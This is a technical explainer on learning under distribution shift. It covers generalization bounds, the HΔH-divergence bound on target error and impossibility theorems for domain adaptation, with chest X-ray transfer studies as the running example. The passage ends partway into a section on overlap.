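# Domain adaptation bounds and the limits of learning under distribution shift

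## What is distribution shift, and why do ordinary guarantees fail under it?

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it is later used on. A spam filter trained on office mail may run on a private mailbox, and a diagnostic model built from one hospital's X-rays may run at another hospital. Most learning methods assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution. When they do not, the accuracy measured beforehand may not carry over to the new data. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that aims to make it carry over. Its theory includes upper bounds on the error for the new data, based on what is known about both sets of data, and impossibility results, which show when no such bound exists.

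Chest X-rays are a useful running example because several groups have measured how much performance drops on films from a new hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on films from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random film with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random film without it (0.5 is chance). The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai films and 0.717 on NIH films, while the NIH network scored 0.750 on new NIH films and 0.695 on Mount Sinai films. Both networks did about as well on films from Indiana University as on films from their own hospital, but the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real drop.

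Later work found wider gaps. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) report that a network trained on Stanford data had an average AUC over six findings of 0.848 on that data and 0.561 on data from a Boston hospital. Shift does not always lower performance, though. Another of their Stanford-trained networks scored 0.816 on Stanford films and 0.880 on a Spanish collection.

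### The vocabulary

Each input x (a chest X-ray) has a label y (pneumonia or not), and a predictor h maps each input to a label. The labelled training pairs (x, y) come from the source distribution, and the predictor will be used and judged on the target distribution. A loss function scores each prediction, and the simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. The average of this loss over a distribution is the probability that h mislabels a new example drawn from it. It is the source error e_S(h) on the source distribution and the target error e_T(h) on the target distribution. The learner cannot observe either error directly, but can compute the sample error ê_S(h), the fraction of the n training examples that h gets wrong. The hypothesis class H is the set of predictors the learner can choose from, for instance every setting of a network's weights.

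The X-ray scores illustrate the problem, but the theorems in this section don't bound them. The scores are AUCs, which measure ranking, and the theorems bound error.

### The guarantee when nothing shifts

If a predictor is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its sample error is an average of n independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average differs from the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 examples, the two differ by more than 0.02 in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

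A learner does not fix its predictor in advance, however. It looks at the data and picks the predictor with the lowest sample error, and among enough candidates some will look good by luck. The argument therefore needs the sample error to be close to the true error for every predictor in H at the same time. This is uniform convergence, or, as *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* puts it, a uniform law of large numbers. For a finite class one gets it by adding up the failure probabilities of all the predictors, setting the total to δ and solving for ε. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

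e_S(h) ≤ ê_S(h) + √[ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added term is about 0.014 for one predictor and about 0.030 for a class of a million. The increase is small because the term depends on the class size only through its logarithm.

Most classes of interest are infinite, so theorists replace ln|H| with a measure of how flexible the class is, usually the VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who tied it to uniform convergence in 1971, according to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). Straight lines in a plane can split three well-placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. With more points than that, the class can no longer fit arbitrary labels, so a good fit starts to be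 evidence of a real pattern. The VC dimension need not match the number of parameters. For example, a family of sine curves with one adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension.

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state the guarantee for a class of VC dimension d. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

e_S(h) ≤ ê_S(h) + √[ (4/n)·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) ]

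For straight lines (d = 3) at 95% confidence, the added term is about 0.12 with 10,000 examples and 0.04 with 100,000. In general the sample must grow in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², as *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) records, so halving the gap ε takes about four times the data. These figures are pessimistic because the theorem has to hold even for the worst possible distribution. Rademacher complexity, an alternative measure, is how well the class can fit random coin-flip labels on the sample at hand. It often gives tighter bounds because it depends on the data.

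### The step that fails

Every line of that argument compares a sample with the distribution that produced it. Kouw and Loog put the break exactly there: Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample error strays from its own true error and is silent about the error on any other distribution. An identity makes the problem visible:

e_T(h) = ê_S(h) + [e_S(h) − ê_S(h)] + [e_T(h) − e_S(h)]

Uniform convergence controls the sampling gap, e_S(h) − ê_S(h), which shrinks as the source sample size n grows, but for a fixed h the shift gap, e_T(h) − e_S(h), does not depend on n.

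Suppose a predictor gets 2% of standing X-rays wrong and 20% of bedside X-rays. At a hospital where 90% of X-rays are standing and the rest are bedside, its error is 3.8%. At a second hospital, where those proportions are reversed, its error is 18.2%. A million more X-rays from the first hospital would make the estimate of its 3.8% error very precise, but the predictor's error at the second would still be 18.2%.

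A held-out test set from the source doesn't help either. Zech and colleagues tested their networks only on patients not seen in training, and they stress that failure at a new hospital differs from ordinary overfitting. The theorem about source error remains true, but it doesn't cover error at the new hospital.

Training can also widen the shift gap, because a learner that minimises source error will use any regularity that lowers it. Zech and colleagues tested this with training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Overall pneumonia prevalence was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test films from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the pooled films and 0.641 in Indiana.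 The network had learned to identify which hospital a film came from, which helped predict pneumonia in the pooled data but not in Indiana. Uniform convergence does not protect against this, because the link between hospital and pneumonia was a real feature of the source distribution rather than an accident of the sample.

Error rates can worsen more than AUC does. Rafferty and Rajan set each network's decision thresholds on source data and kept them fixed on the target data, as a hospital without labels would have to. One network trained on NIH films had, averaged over the six findings, a sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) of 0.808 and a specificity (the share of true negatives it clears) of 0.755 on NIH data. On the Boston films it flagged practically everything, with a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001.

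### Covariate, label and concept shift

When a classifier trained on X-rays at Mount Sinai is used at another hospital, the joint distribution of an X-ray x and its label y may change. This distribution factors as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of films changes, but the probability of pneumonia given a film stays the same. Most Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. Scanners and image processing also differ. The shift is purely covariate if any given film would have the same probability of pneumonia at both sites.

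Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, changes how common each label is but not the distribution of films within each class. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of NIH films. At a threshold that caught 95% of pneumonia cases, the Mount Sinai network also flagged about 57% of the films without pneumonia. If both rates stayed the same, about 47% of flagged films would show pneumonia at Mount Sinai's prevalence and 2% at NIH's. So label shift also changes p(y|x), but the change in class frequencies fully determines how.

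AUC depends only on how films look within each class, so pure label shift does not change it. The drop in the Mount Sinai network's AUC from 0.802 to 0.717 must therefore have another cause.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), typically because the meaning of the label changes. Textbook definitions often hold p(x) fixed to isolate the effect. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai films marked a case positive whenever the radiologist's report listed pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites. The same film could therefore be labelled positive at Mount Sinai and negative at NIH, and a classifier that sees only the image could not match both labels.

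Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that concept shift is the main problem with chest X-rays. Their most direct evidence comes from NIH images that other groups later relabelled. For pneumonia, agreement between the old and new labels was as low as 10% on the F1 score. They also argue that covariate shift alone would not explain why more than half of the diagnoses transfer well while the rest vary widely. This argument is weaker, because a new scanner could easily blur a faint nodule but leave an enlarged heart plain to see. Their data do show that target error is only as meaningful as the labels that define it, which the definitions hide. They suggest calling the output of a model trained on NIH labels "NIH Pneumonia" rather than pneumonia.

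Real shifts mix all three kinds, and the proportions matter because the remedies differ.

### Overlap

Overlap holds when every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. It fails, for example, if the classifier was trained only on films of adults and the new hospital treats children. Source data then provide no direct information about part of the target, even if p(y|x) never changes. Corrections that reweight source examples by the ratio of target to source density also fail, because the source density in the denominator is zero for those inputs.

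Overlap can fail easily, and whether it holds depends on how one describes the input. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the film alone, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. If a program can tell two sets of images apart that reliably, hardly any image is plausible under both distributions, so overlap in raw pixels is close to failing. Overlap in medically relevant features, such as the opacity of a lung, may still hold.

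### What the learner knows about the target

With no target data at all, the learner must rely entirely on assumptions about how the new hospital might differ.

Most of the theory concerns unlabelled inputs, because hospitals have plenty of films but radiologists' time is expensive. Unlabelled films can show whether p(x) has changed, but not whether p(y|x) has, since two hospitals could have identical sets of films and label them by different rules. The impossibility theorems build on this ambiguity.

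A few labelled target examples make it possible to estimate the target error, because the ordinary guarantee applies to them directly. For one predictor fixed in advance, 100 random labelled films give the target error to within about 0.14 at 95% confidence, and 1,000 films give it to within about 0.04. At NIH's prevalence, though, 100 films would contain about one case of pneumonia, far too few to estimate how many cases the predictor misses.

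### What would make a guarantee useful

A guarantee for the target applies to a given problem only if its conditions hold there. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, point out that in practice one has to assume these conditions hold, so every adaptive classifier fails on some problem.

A bound should also be computable from data the learner has. Redko and colleagues tabulate the main bounds and mark those with a term that nobody can estimate in the setting the bound addresses. Most of the bounds have such a term, including the best-known bound on target error, where that term depends on target labels.

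Finally, the bound has to be well below what one could claim without any theory. For a class of VC dimension 10,000 and 10,000 training examples, the formula above adds 2.6 to the sample error. The resulting bound is correct but useless, since no error exceeds 1. Often one can guarantee an error far below 1 without any theory. A program that answers "healthy" to every NIH film is wrong 1.2% of the time, so a proof that some network's error there is at most 5% would not show that the network does better than this program.

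## How can target error be bounded by source error?

A bound on target error has to limit the shift gap e_T(h) − e_S(h), which more source data does not shrink. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) limits it with two quantities. The first measures how much the two input distributions differ and can be estimated from unlabelled data. The second is the best single predictor's combined error on both distributions, which depends on target labels.

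### A first bound, with total variation

A direct way to compare two distributions is to look for the event whose probability differs most between them. Twice that difference is the total variation distance, also called the L1 distance:

d_1(S, T) = 2 · max over all events B of |Pr_S[B] − Pr_T[B]|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no inputs in common. Let f_S(x) and f_T(x) be the probabilities that input x has label 1 in the source and in the target. Ben-David and colleagues first prove that, for every predictor h,

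e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + d_1(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

where E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. The proof changes one thing at a time. Take the error of h on source inputs with source labels, and swap in the target's labelling rule while keeping the inputs. The error rises by at most the average difference between the two rules on source inputs. Then swap the source inputs for target inputs. The error rises by at most d_1 (in fact by at most half of it, so the theorem is looser than it needs to be). Swapping in the opposite order gives the other average, and the bound can use whichever is smaller. Under covariate shift the two rules agree, so the last term is zero.

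The d_1 term is often far too large. *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) gives an example of two distributions over the real numbers that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5 but still have a total variation distance of 0.2. Hardly any application would treat them as different.

In general, d_1 also cannot be estimated reliably from finite samples. If we draw 1,000 points from each of two identical continuous distributions, the samples will have no point in common, so the event "x is one of the 1,000 target points" has frequency 1 in the target sample and 0 in the other. The naive estimate of d_1 is therefore 2, its maximum, although the true value is 0. More sophisticated estimators also fail. Kifer and colleagues cite a theorem by Batu and others, which shows that when inputs can take n possible values, some pairs of distributions have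 a total variation distance of at least 1/3, yet no test is likely to tell them apart with fewer than about n^(2/3) samples. A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2^256 values, which makes n^(2/3) more than 10^51. For real-valued inputs, no sample size is enough.

### Comparing only the events that matter

Kifer and colleagues wanted to notice when a stream of measurements changes, and their solution was to fix in advance a family A of events that the user cares about, such as all intervals. The A-distance is the same formula as total variation, with the maximum taken over events in A only. Samples can estimate it when A is simple enough. Take m points from each distribution and compare, for each event in A, the difference between its two sample frequencies with the difference between its two true probabilities. The chance that any event in A is off by ε or more is below

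4 · Π(2m) · exp(−mε²/4)

Here Π(2m) is the largest number of distinct subsets that events in A can pick out of 2m points. Intervals can pick out about 200 million subsets of 20,000 points on a line, so with 10,000 points from each distribution, the chance that the estimate for some interval is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 1%. If A has finite VC dimension d, Π(2m) grows only polynomially, roughly as (2m)^d, and the exponential factor drives the bound to zero as m grows. If A contains every event, Π(2m) is 2^(2m), and the bound never falls below 1.

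Which family suits a bound on error? The proof below needs to know how often two predictors in H disagree, so the events it has to cover are the sets of inputs on which some h and some h′ give different answers. Ben-David and colleagues call the family of all such sets HΔH, for "symmetric difference", and define

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

This is the HΔH-divergence. The H-divergence, d_H, is a simpler relative that compares how often each single predictor answers 1:

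d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over h in H of |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|

Neither can exceed total variation, because both take a maximum over fewer events. In the ninth-decimal example, if H contains the predictors that output 1 above some threshold, any two of them disagree on an interval, so the HΔH-divergence is about two billionths.

### The derivation

Let e_S(h, h′) be the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source input, and e_T(h, h′) the same probability for a target input. These probabilities satisfy a triangle inequality. With binary labels, if h is wrong on an input, any other predictor is either wrong there too or disagrees with h. So the error of h is at most the other predictor's error plus the probability that the two predictors disagree.

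As the third predictor, take the member of H with the smallest sum of source and target error. Call it h*, and call that sum λ, the joint error:

λ = e_S(h*) + e_T(h*)

The bound then takes three steps.

1. By the triangle inequality on the target, e_T(h) ≤ e_T(h*) + e_T(h, h*).
2. Both h and h* belong to H, so by the definition of the divergence, e_T(h, h*) ≤ e_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T).
3. By the triangle inequality on the source, e_S(h, h*) ≤ e_S(h) + e_S(h*).

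Substituting each step into the one before gives, for every h in H,

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The same steps work with source and target exchanged, so ½ d_HΔH + λ also limits how much lower the target error can be.

Step 2 requires disagreement sets. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) stated the bound with d_H in place of ½ d_HΔH, and that version fails for some classes. Suppose H contains just two predictors for chest X-rays. One predicts pneumonia when the film shows an opacity, and the other when the film has a portable-scanner mark. At the source hospital, half the films have both features and half have neither. At the target hospital, every film has exactly one of them, half of each kind. Each predictor predicts pneumonia on half the films at both hospitals, so d_H is 0. If opacity determines the label everywhere,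 λ is also 0. The scanner-mark predictor has a source error of 0, so the 2006 bound puts its target error at 0, but its target error is 1. The two predictors never disagree at the source and always disagree at the target, so ½ d_HΔH is 1 and the 2010 bound is 1, which is correct.

A learner has samples rather than distributions, so each estimated quantity needs a margin. Let the learner have n labelled source examples and m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and let d̂_HΔH be the divergence between the two unlabelled samples. Combining the 2010 theorem with the VC guarantee for source error, and giving each half of the failure probability δ, yields, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

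e_T(h) ≤ ê_S(h) + √[ (4/n)·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(8/δ)) ] + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4·√[ (2d·ln(2m) + ln(4/δ)) / m ] + λ

The 2d comes from the paper's estimate that the VC dimension of the disagreement sets is at most twice that of H. The constant 4 could be 2, since the bound uses only half the divergence.

For thresholds on a line (d = 1), with 10,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the two margins are 0.08 and 0.20. With a million of each, they are 0.009 and 0.023. Classes with larger d need far more data. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on a linear classifier of product reviews with d = 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews, the divergence margin alone is about 9.7, and reducing it to 0.1 would take close to 100 million reviews from each domain. The researchers say they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers,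 and they used the experiments only to check how its terms behave.

### A worked example

Let source inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs uniform on [0.2, 1.2]. In both domains, the label is 1 when x is at least 0.5. H contains all threshold predictors, which output 1 when x is at least some t.

The threshold 0.5 is in H and makes no errors on either distribution, so λ = 0. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them. The interval from 0 to 0.2 has probability 0.2 under the source and 0 under the target, and no interval has a larger difference, so half the divergence is 0.2. The bound is therefore source error plus 0.2. A threshold at 0.6 is wrong on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, which make up a tenth of each distribution, so its target error is 0.1 and the bound is 0.3.

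| Threshold t | Source error | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For the threshold at 0.6, the bound is three times the true error. All of the slack comes from step 2, which uses the largest change in disagreement between source and target for any pair in H, rather than the change for the pair 0.6 and 0.5. Those two thresholds disagree equally often under both distributions, so their change is zero. The pair that sets the divergence, 0 and 0.2, disagrees only on inputs that never occur in the target. The triangle inequalities add no slack because h* is the true labelling rule, so both hold with equality.

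One cannot simply subtract the slack, because a single number has to cover every predictor in H, including the threshold at 1.2 in the last row. That threshold predicts 0 for every input, and its target error equals the bound exactly. If H contained only thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7, any two of them would disagree only where the two distributions have the same density. The divergence would then be 0, and the bound for the threshold at 0.6 would be 0.1, its true error.

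Noisy labels make the triangle inequalities loose too. If a random 10% of the labels in both distributions are flipped, the threshold 0.5 is still the best predictor, with error 0.1 on each, so λ is 0.2. The bound on its target error is now 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, while the true target error is 0.1. The noise adds 0.1 to the source error and 0.2 to λ, so the bound would be 0.3 even with no shift.

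### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Computing a divergence directly would mean searching over all events in a family. Ben-David and colleagues turned the search into an ordinary classification problem. Mix equal numbers of source and target inputs, label each by where it came from, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns the set A to the target, its error is

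err = ½ · (Pr_S[A] + 1 − Pr_T[A])

Rearranged, Pr_T[A] − Pr_S[A] = 1 − 2·err. The classifier with the lowest error has therefore found the set with the largest difference, and, for a class that contains the opposite of each of its predictors,

d_H = 2 · (1 − 2 · lowest err)

The estimated divergence is 0 when the domain classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is perfect. In the worked example, the best single threshold for separating source from target is wrong 40% of the time, which gives 0.4. The hospital classifier of Zech and colleagues was wrong on about 0.035% of a balanced mixture, which gives 1.9986. For a class H rich enough to contain that network and the constant answer "healthy", half the HΔH-divergence is about 0.999, so the bound guarantees nothing about pneumonia error.

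In practice nobody finds the lowest error, because even approximating the error of the best linear separator is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known or expected. Practitioners instead train a classifier by standard methods and put its error into the formula, which gives the proxy A-distance. A trained classifier can't do better than the best one, so apart from sampling error, the proxy can't exceed d_H. For linear classifiers, d_H is no larger than d_HΔH. The proxy therefore gives a lower limit on the divergence, but a guarantee needs an upper limit, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge in both papers. A high proxy value shows that the two domains differ in a way that H can detect. When the value is low, the domains may still differ, as in the X-ray example above, where d_H was 0.

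The proxy can still help predict which transfers will go badly. In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger on about 2,500 words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three representations of the words. They estimated the proxy from a million words of unlabelled text.

| Representation | Training loss (Huber) | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
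|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

Structural correspondence learning describes each feature by how often it occurs with features common to both kinds of text. It had the lowest target error and did well on both quantities that matter in the bound. The random projection brought the two kinds of text equally close together but lost most of the information about grammar. The original features easily beat the random projection even though their proxy for the divergence was 1.796, which would make even half the divergence about 0.9. With only three representations compared, the results are consistent with a trade-off but don't show how to weigh the two terms.

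In their 2010 experiments, Ben-David and colleagues classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. Sources with a larger proxy distance from clothing gave higher target error. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above ½, so the theory predicted the order of the errors but not their size.

### What λ contains

The learner can estimate source error from its labelled data and, in principle, the divergence from unlabelled data, subject to the difficulties above. It cannot estimate λ, because that requires the target error of h*. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would have little need to adapt a source classifier. For the review data, they judged λ negligible and dropped it, reasoning that some words are positive or negative whatever the product.

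Concept shift can make λ large. Suppose source and target inputs are both uniform on [0, 1], and the label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5 in the source and at 0.7 in the target. A learner given source labels finds the threshold 0.5, which has source error 0 and target error 0.2. The divergence is 0 because the two input distributions are identical. The bound still holds because λ is 0.2, the smallest possible sum of source and target errors, which any threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 achieves. The learner cannot compute λ without target labels, and impossibility theorems prove that some assumption about it is unavoidable.

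λ can also be large because H has no good predictor for the task or because the labels are noisy. In ordinary learning a poor class gives itself away through high training error. In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues note that this warning can fail under shift, since a labelling rule can agree with some member of H on the source and be far from all of them on the target. They expected such cases not to arise in realistic problems with a rich enough H. The poor agreement on pneumonia in the relabelled NIH films suggests otherwise.

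When a label is rare, λ can be small even if two hospitals mean entirely different things by "pneumonia". Suppose each hospital applies the label to 1.2% of its films, and no film would get it at both. A predictor that always answers "healthy" has error 0.012 at each hospital, so λ is at most 0.024. The bound can then be small and valid without guaranteeing that the classifier finds pneumonia at either hospital.

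One might prefer a bound that shows concept shift openly. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, propose one. For predictors that answer 0 or 1, their divergence term amounts to ½ d_HΔH, so the bound reads

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

The last term is the one from the total variation bound. It doesn't depend on H, it is zero under covariate shift, and label noise common to both distributions doesn't increase it. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) explains that λ appears because the proof applies the triangle inequality through h*, and that a small change, going through the labelling functions f_S and f_T instead, removes it.

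That substitution requires the labelling functions to be in H or close to it, because the HΔH-divergence covers only disagreements between members of H. The 2024 paper states this condition, but the theorem of Zhao and colleagues omits it. Without it the inequality can be false. Suppose H contains only "always healthy" and "always pneumonia". These two disagree on every film, so the divergence is 0 for any pair of hospitals. If the source hospital has only healthy patients, the target hospital has only pneumonia patients, and the same correct rule labels both, the last term is 0 too. "Always healthy" then has a source error of 0, a supposed bound of 0 and a target error of 1. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, λ is 1 here, because each predictor is entirely wrong at one of the hospitals. So λ covers both concept shift and the limitations of H, and a bound that separates out concept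 shift needs an assumption about H. The last term also depends on target labels, so removing λ doesn't make the bound computable.

### The choice of H

Adding predictors to H never raises λ, because λ is a minimum over H, and never lowers the divergence, because the divergence is a maximum over pairs in H. Zhao and colleagues note that the H-divergence between any two distributions is 0 if H contains only the two constant predictors, and becomes total variation if H contains every possible predictor. The same holds for the HΔH-divergence.

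An example similar to the ninth-decimal one has both effects. Source and target inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], except that the ninth decimal digit is always even in the source and always odd in the target. The digit represents a faint scanner artefact that differs between hospitals and is irrelevant to the diagnosis. In both distributions, the label is 1 when x lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Class H | ½ divergence | λ | Total added to source error |
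|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answers | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Thresholds | about 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Intervals | about 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| All predictors | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Intervals do best because they can express the labelling rule but are too coarse to pick up the ninth digit. A richer class also has a larger VC dimension, which widens both sampling margins. Redko and colleagues illustrate the effect of H by running two domain classifiers on the same intermingled samples. The linear classifier could not separate source from target, but the nonlinear one largely could, so the same shift was small for the linear class and large for the nonlinear one.

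In this example, both distributions share a labelling rule, so source error shows which classes are too limited. If only the target's positive interval changes, to between 0.5 and 0.9, every source error and divergence stays the same, but λ for intervals rises from 0 to 0.4. For the class of all predictors, λ stays at 0 because a predictor can use the ninth digit to choose between the two rules. But the divergence for that class is still 1, and a learner with no target labels could not find that predictor.

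## Why can no learner guarantee transfer without assumptions about the shift?

The bound on target error contains λ, which the learner cannot compute without target labels. The bound describes a learner that fits the source data and uses the unlabelled target inputs only to measure how far apart the domains are. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that an algorithm cannot avoid the dependence on λ by using those inputs to choose its predictor, unless it has further knowledge about the shift.

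### What would count as a guarantee

In this setting, a learner is any function that takes n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target inputs and returns a predictor. It may reweight the source data, learn new features or ignore the target inputs. The predictor need not belong to H, but the learner succeeds if the predictor's target error is at most ε above that of the best predictor in H.

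A condition on the source and target suffices for domain adaptation if a single learner succeeds on every pair of distributions that meets it. More exactly, for any ε and δ, there must be sample sizes n and m, the same for every such pair, with which the learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The paper examines three conditions that researchers often assume: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are sufficient for transfer. Ignoring sampling error, h* has source error at most λ, so the predictor with the lowest source error does too, and the bound limits its target error to ½ d_HΔH + 2λ. This argument does not require covariate shift. The two impossibility theorems show that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two conditions is not sufficient.

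### Covariate shift with a small divergence

Twelve points are numbered from 0 to 11. Source inputs are uniform over the six odd points, and target inputs are uniform over the six even points. H contains thresholds, which here output 1 below some t and 0 from t upwards. Every odd point has label 0.

Suppose the even points follow either rule g, which labels them all 1, or rule g′, which labels them all 0. Covariate shift holds under both rules because no point occurs in both domains, so no point can have different labels in the two domains.

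| Predictor | Source error | Target error under g | Target error under g′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 below t = 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 below t = 3 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |
| 1 below t = 11 | 5/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Odd and even points alternate, so an interval can contain at most one more point of one kind than of the other. Half the divergence is therefore 1/6. Under g, the smallest sum of source and target errors for any threshold is λ = 5/6. "Always 0" has no source error and is wrong on the whole target, so its bound of 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1 equals its actual target error. (The paper gives rougher values for the divergence and λ, based on the spacing between points.) With 1,000 points in each domain, half the divergence is 0.001 and λ is 0.999.

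Under g′, the divergence is the same but λ is 0, and "always 0" is perfect in both domains.

The proof of the theorem rests on comparing g with g′:

1. The learner sees odd points with label 0 and even points with no label. Its input therefore has the same distribution under g as under g′.
2. Whatever predictor it returns, each of the predictor's answers on an even point is wrong under exactly one of the two rules. The predictor's target error under g and its target error under g′ therefore sum to 1.
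3. So for every input the learner could receive, its target error is at least 1/2 under g or under g′. The probability that this happens under g and the probability that it happens under g′ add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. Choose that rule as the true one.

The learner then has a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, although some predictor in H makes no target errors. The argument also covers learners that use random numbers, since those numbers can be treated as part of the input. Larger samples don't help, because even a learner that knew both input distributions exactly would have no information about which rule is true, though a single labelled target example would identify it.

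The same argument works for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The class must be too coarse to separate odd points from even ones, because otherwise the divergence would be large.

No method can estimate λ from the same data either, because with twelve points λ is 5/6 under g and 0 under g′, and the data look identical in both cases.

### Covariate shift with a small λ

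A small λ alone does not guarantee transfer either. In a simplified version of the paper's construction, all source inputs have label 1, with 95% to the left of the twelve points and 5% on the odd points. All target inputs fall on the even points, as before.

If the even points have label 1, "always 1" is right everywhere and λ is 0. If they have label 0, a threshold just to the left of the twelve points is right on the whole target and wrong on only 5% of the source, so λ is at most 0.05. The learner again can't tell the two cases apart, so its target errors in them again sum to 1. λ stays small because the region containing the whole target holds only 5% of the source. The risk shows up in the divergence, half of which is 0.95, and not in λ.

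The X-ray equivalent would be a source hospital where one film in twenty comes from a bedside scanner and a target hospital where every film does. Some predictor would do well at both hospitals, but the source data give little reason to prefer it.

Ben-David and colleagues describe a small divergence and a small λ as both necessary, meaning that the guarantee no longer holds if either assumption is dropped. Adaptation can still succeed when one of them is large. Redko and colleagues blur this distinction when they summarise the results as showing that solving an adaptation problem requires both conditions. The original paper contains a counterexample to that summary.

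### Reweighting can rescue a learner or ruin it

That counterexample is one of a pair of problems about reweighting. Reweighting assigns weights to the source examples so that the weighted source sample resembles the unlabelled target sample, then trains on the weighted data. The paper's version picks the weights that minimise the HΔH-divergence between the two samples.

Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with label 1 up to 0.85, label 0 from 0.85 to 0.95, and label 1 above 0.95. Target inputs are uniform on [0.95, 1]. H contains the same thresholds as before, and both learners have large samples.

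A learner that fits the unweighted source data must misclassify one of the two regions at the top. Answering 1 everywhere gets 10% of the source wrong, while answering 0 from 0.85 upwards gets only 5% wrong, so it chooses the threshold 0.85. A learner that reweights gives nearly all the weight to source examples above 0.95, which all have label 1, so it answers 1 there.

| Target labels on [0.95, 1] | Target error without reweighting | Target error with reweighting | λ |
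|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| All 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

Reweighting solves the problem completely if the target labels are 1, even though half the divergence is 0.95. If the target labels are 0, reweighting turns a perfect predictor into one that is always wrong. The distribution of the labelled source sample is the same in both cases, and so is that of the unlabelled target sample, so a practitioner could not use any test on these samples to decide which method to use. The bound doesn't help either, since it exceeds 1 for both learners in both cases.

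The case with target labels 0 breaks covariate shift, because inputs above 0.95 have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. But reweighting can fail even when covariate shift holds. The paper's proof for small λ replaces the inputs above 0.95 with interleaved points, odd ones for the source and even ones for the target, so covariate shift holds under either labelling. The method compares distributions only through intervals, so it moves the weight to the odd points and gives the even points the same label, whether or not it is correct.

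### Why this doesn't contradict what overlap gives

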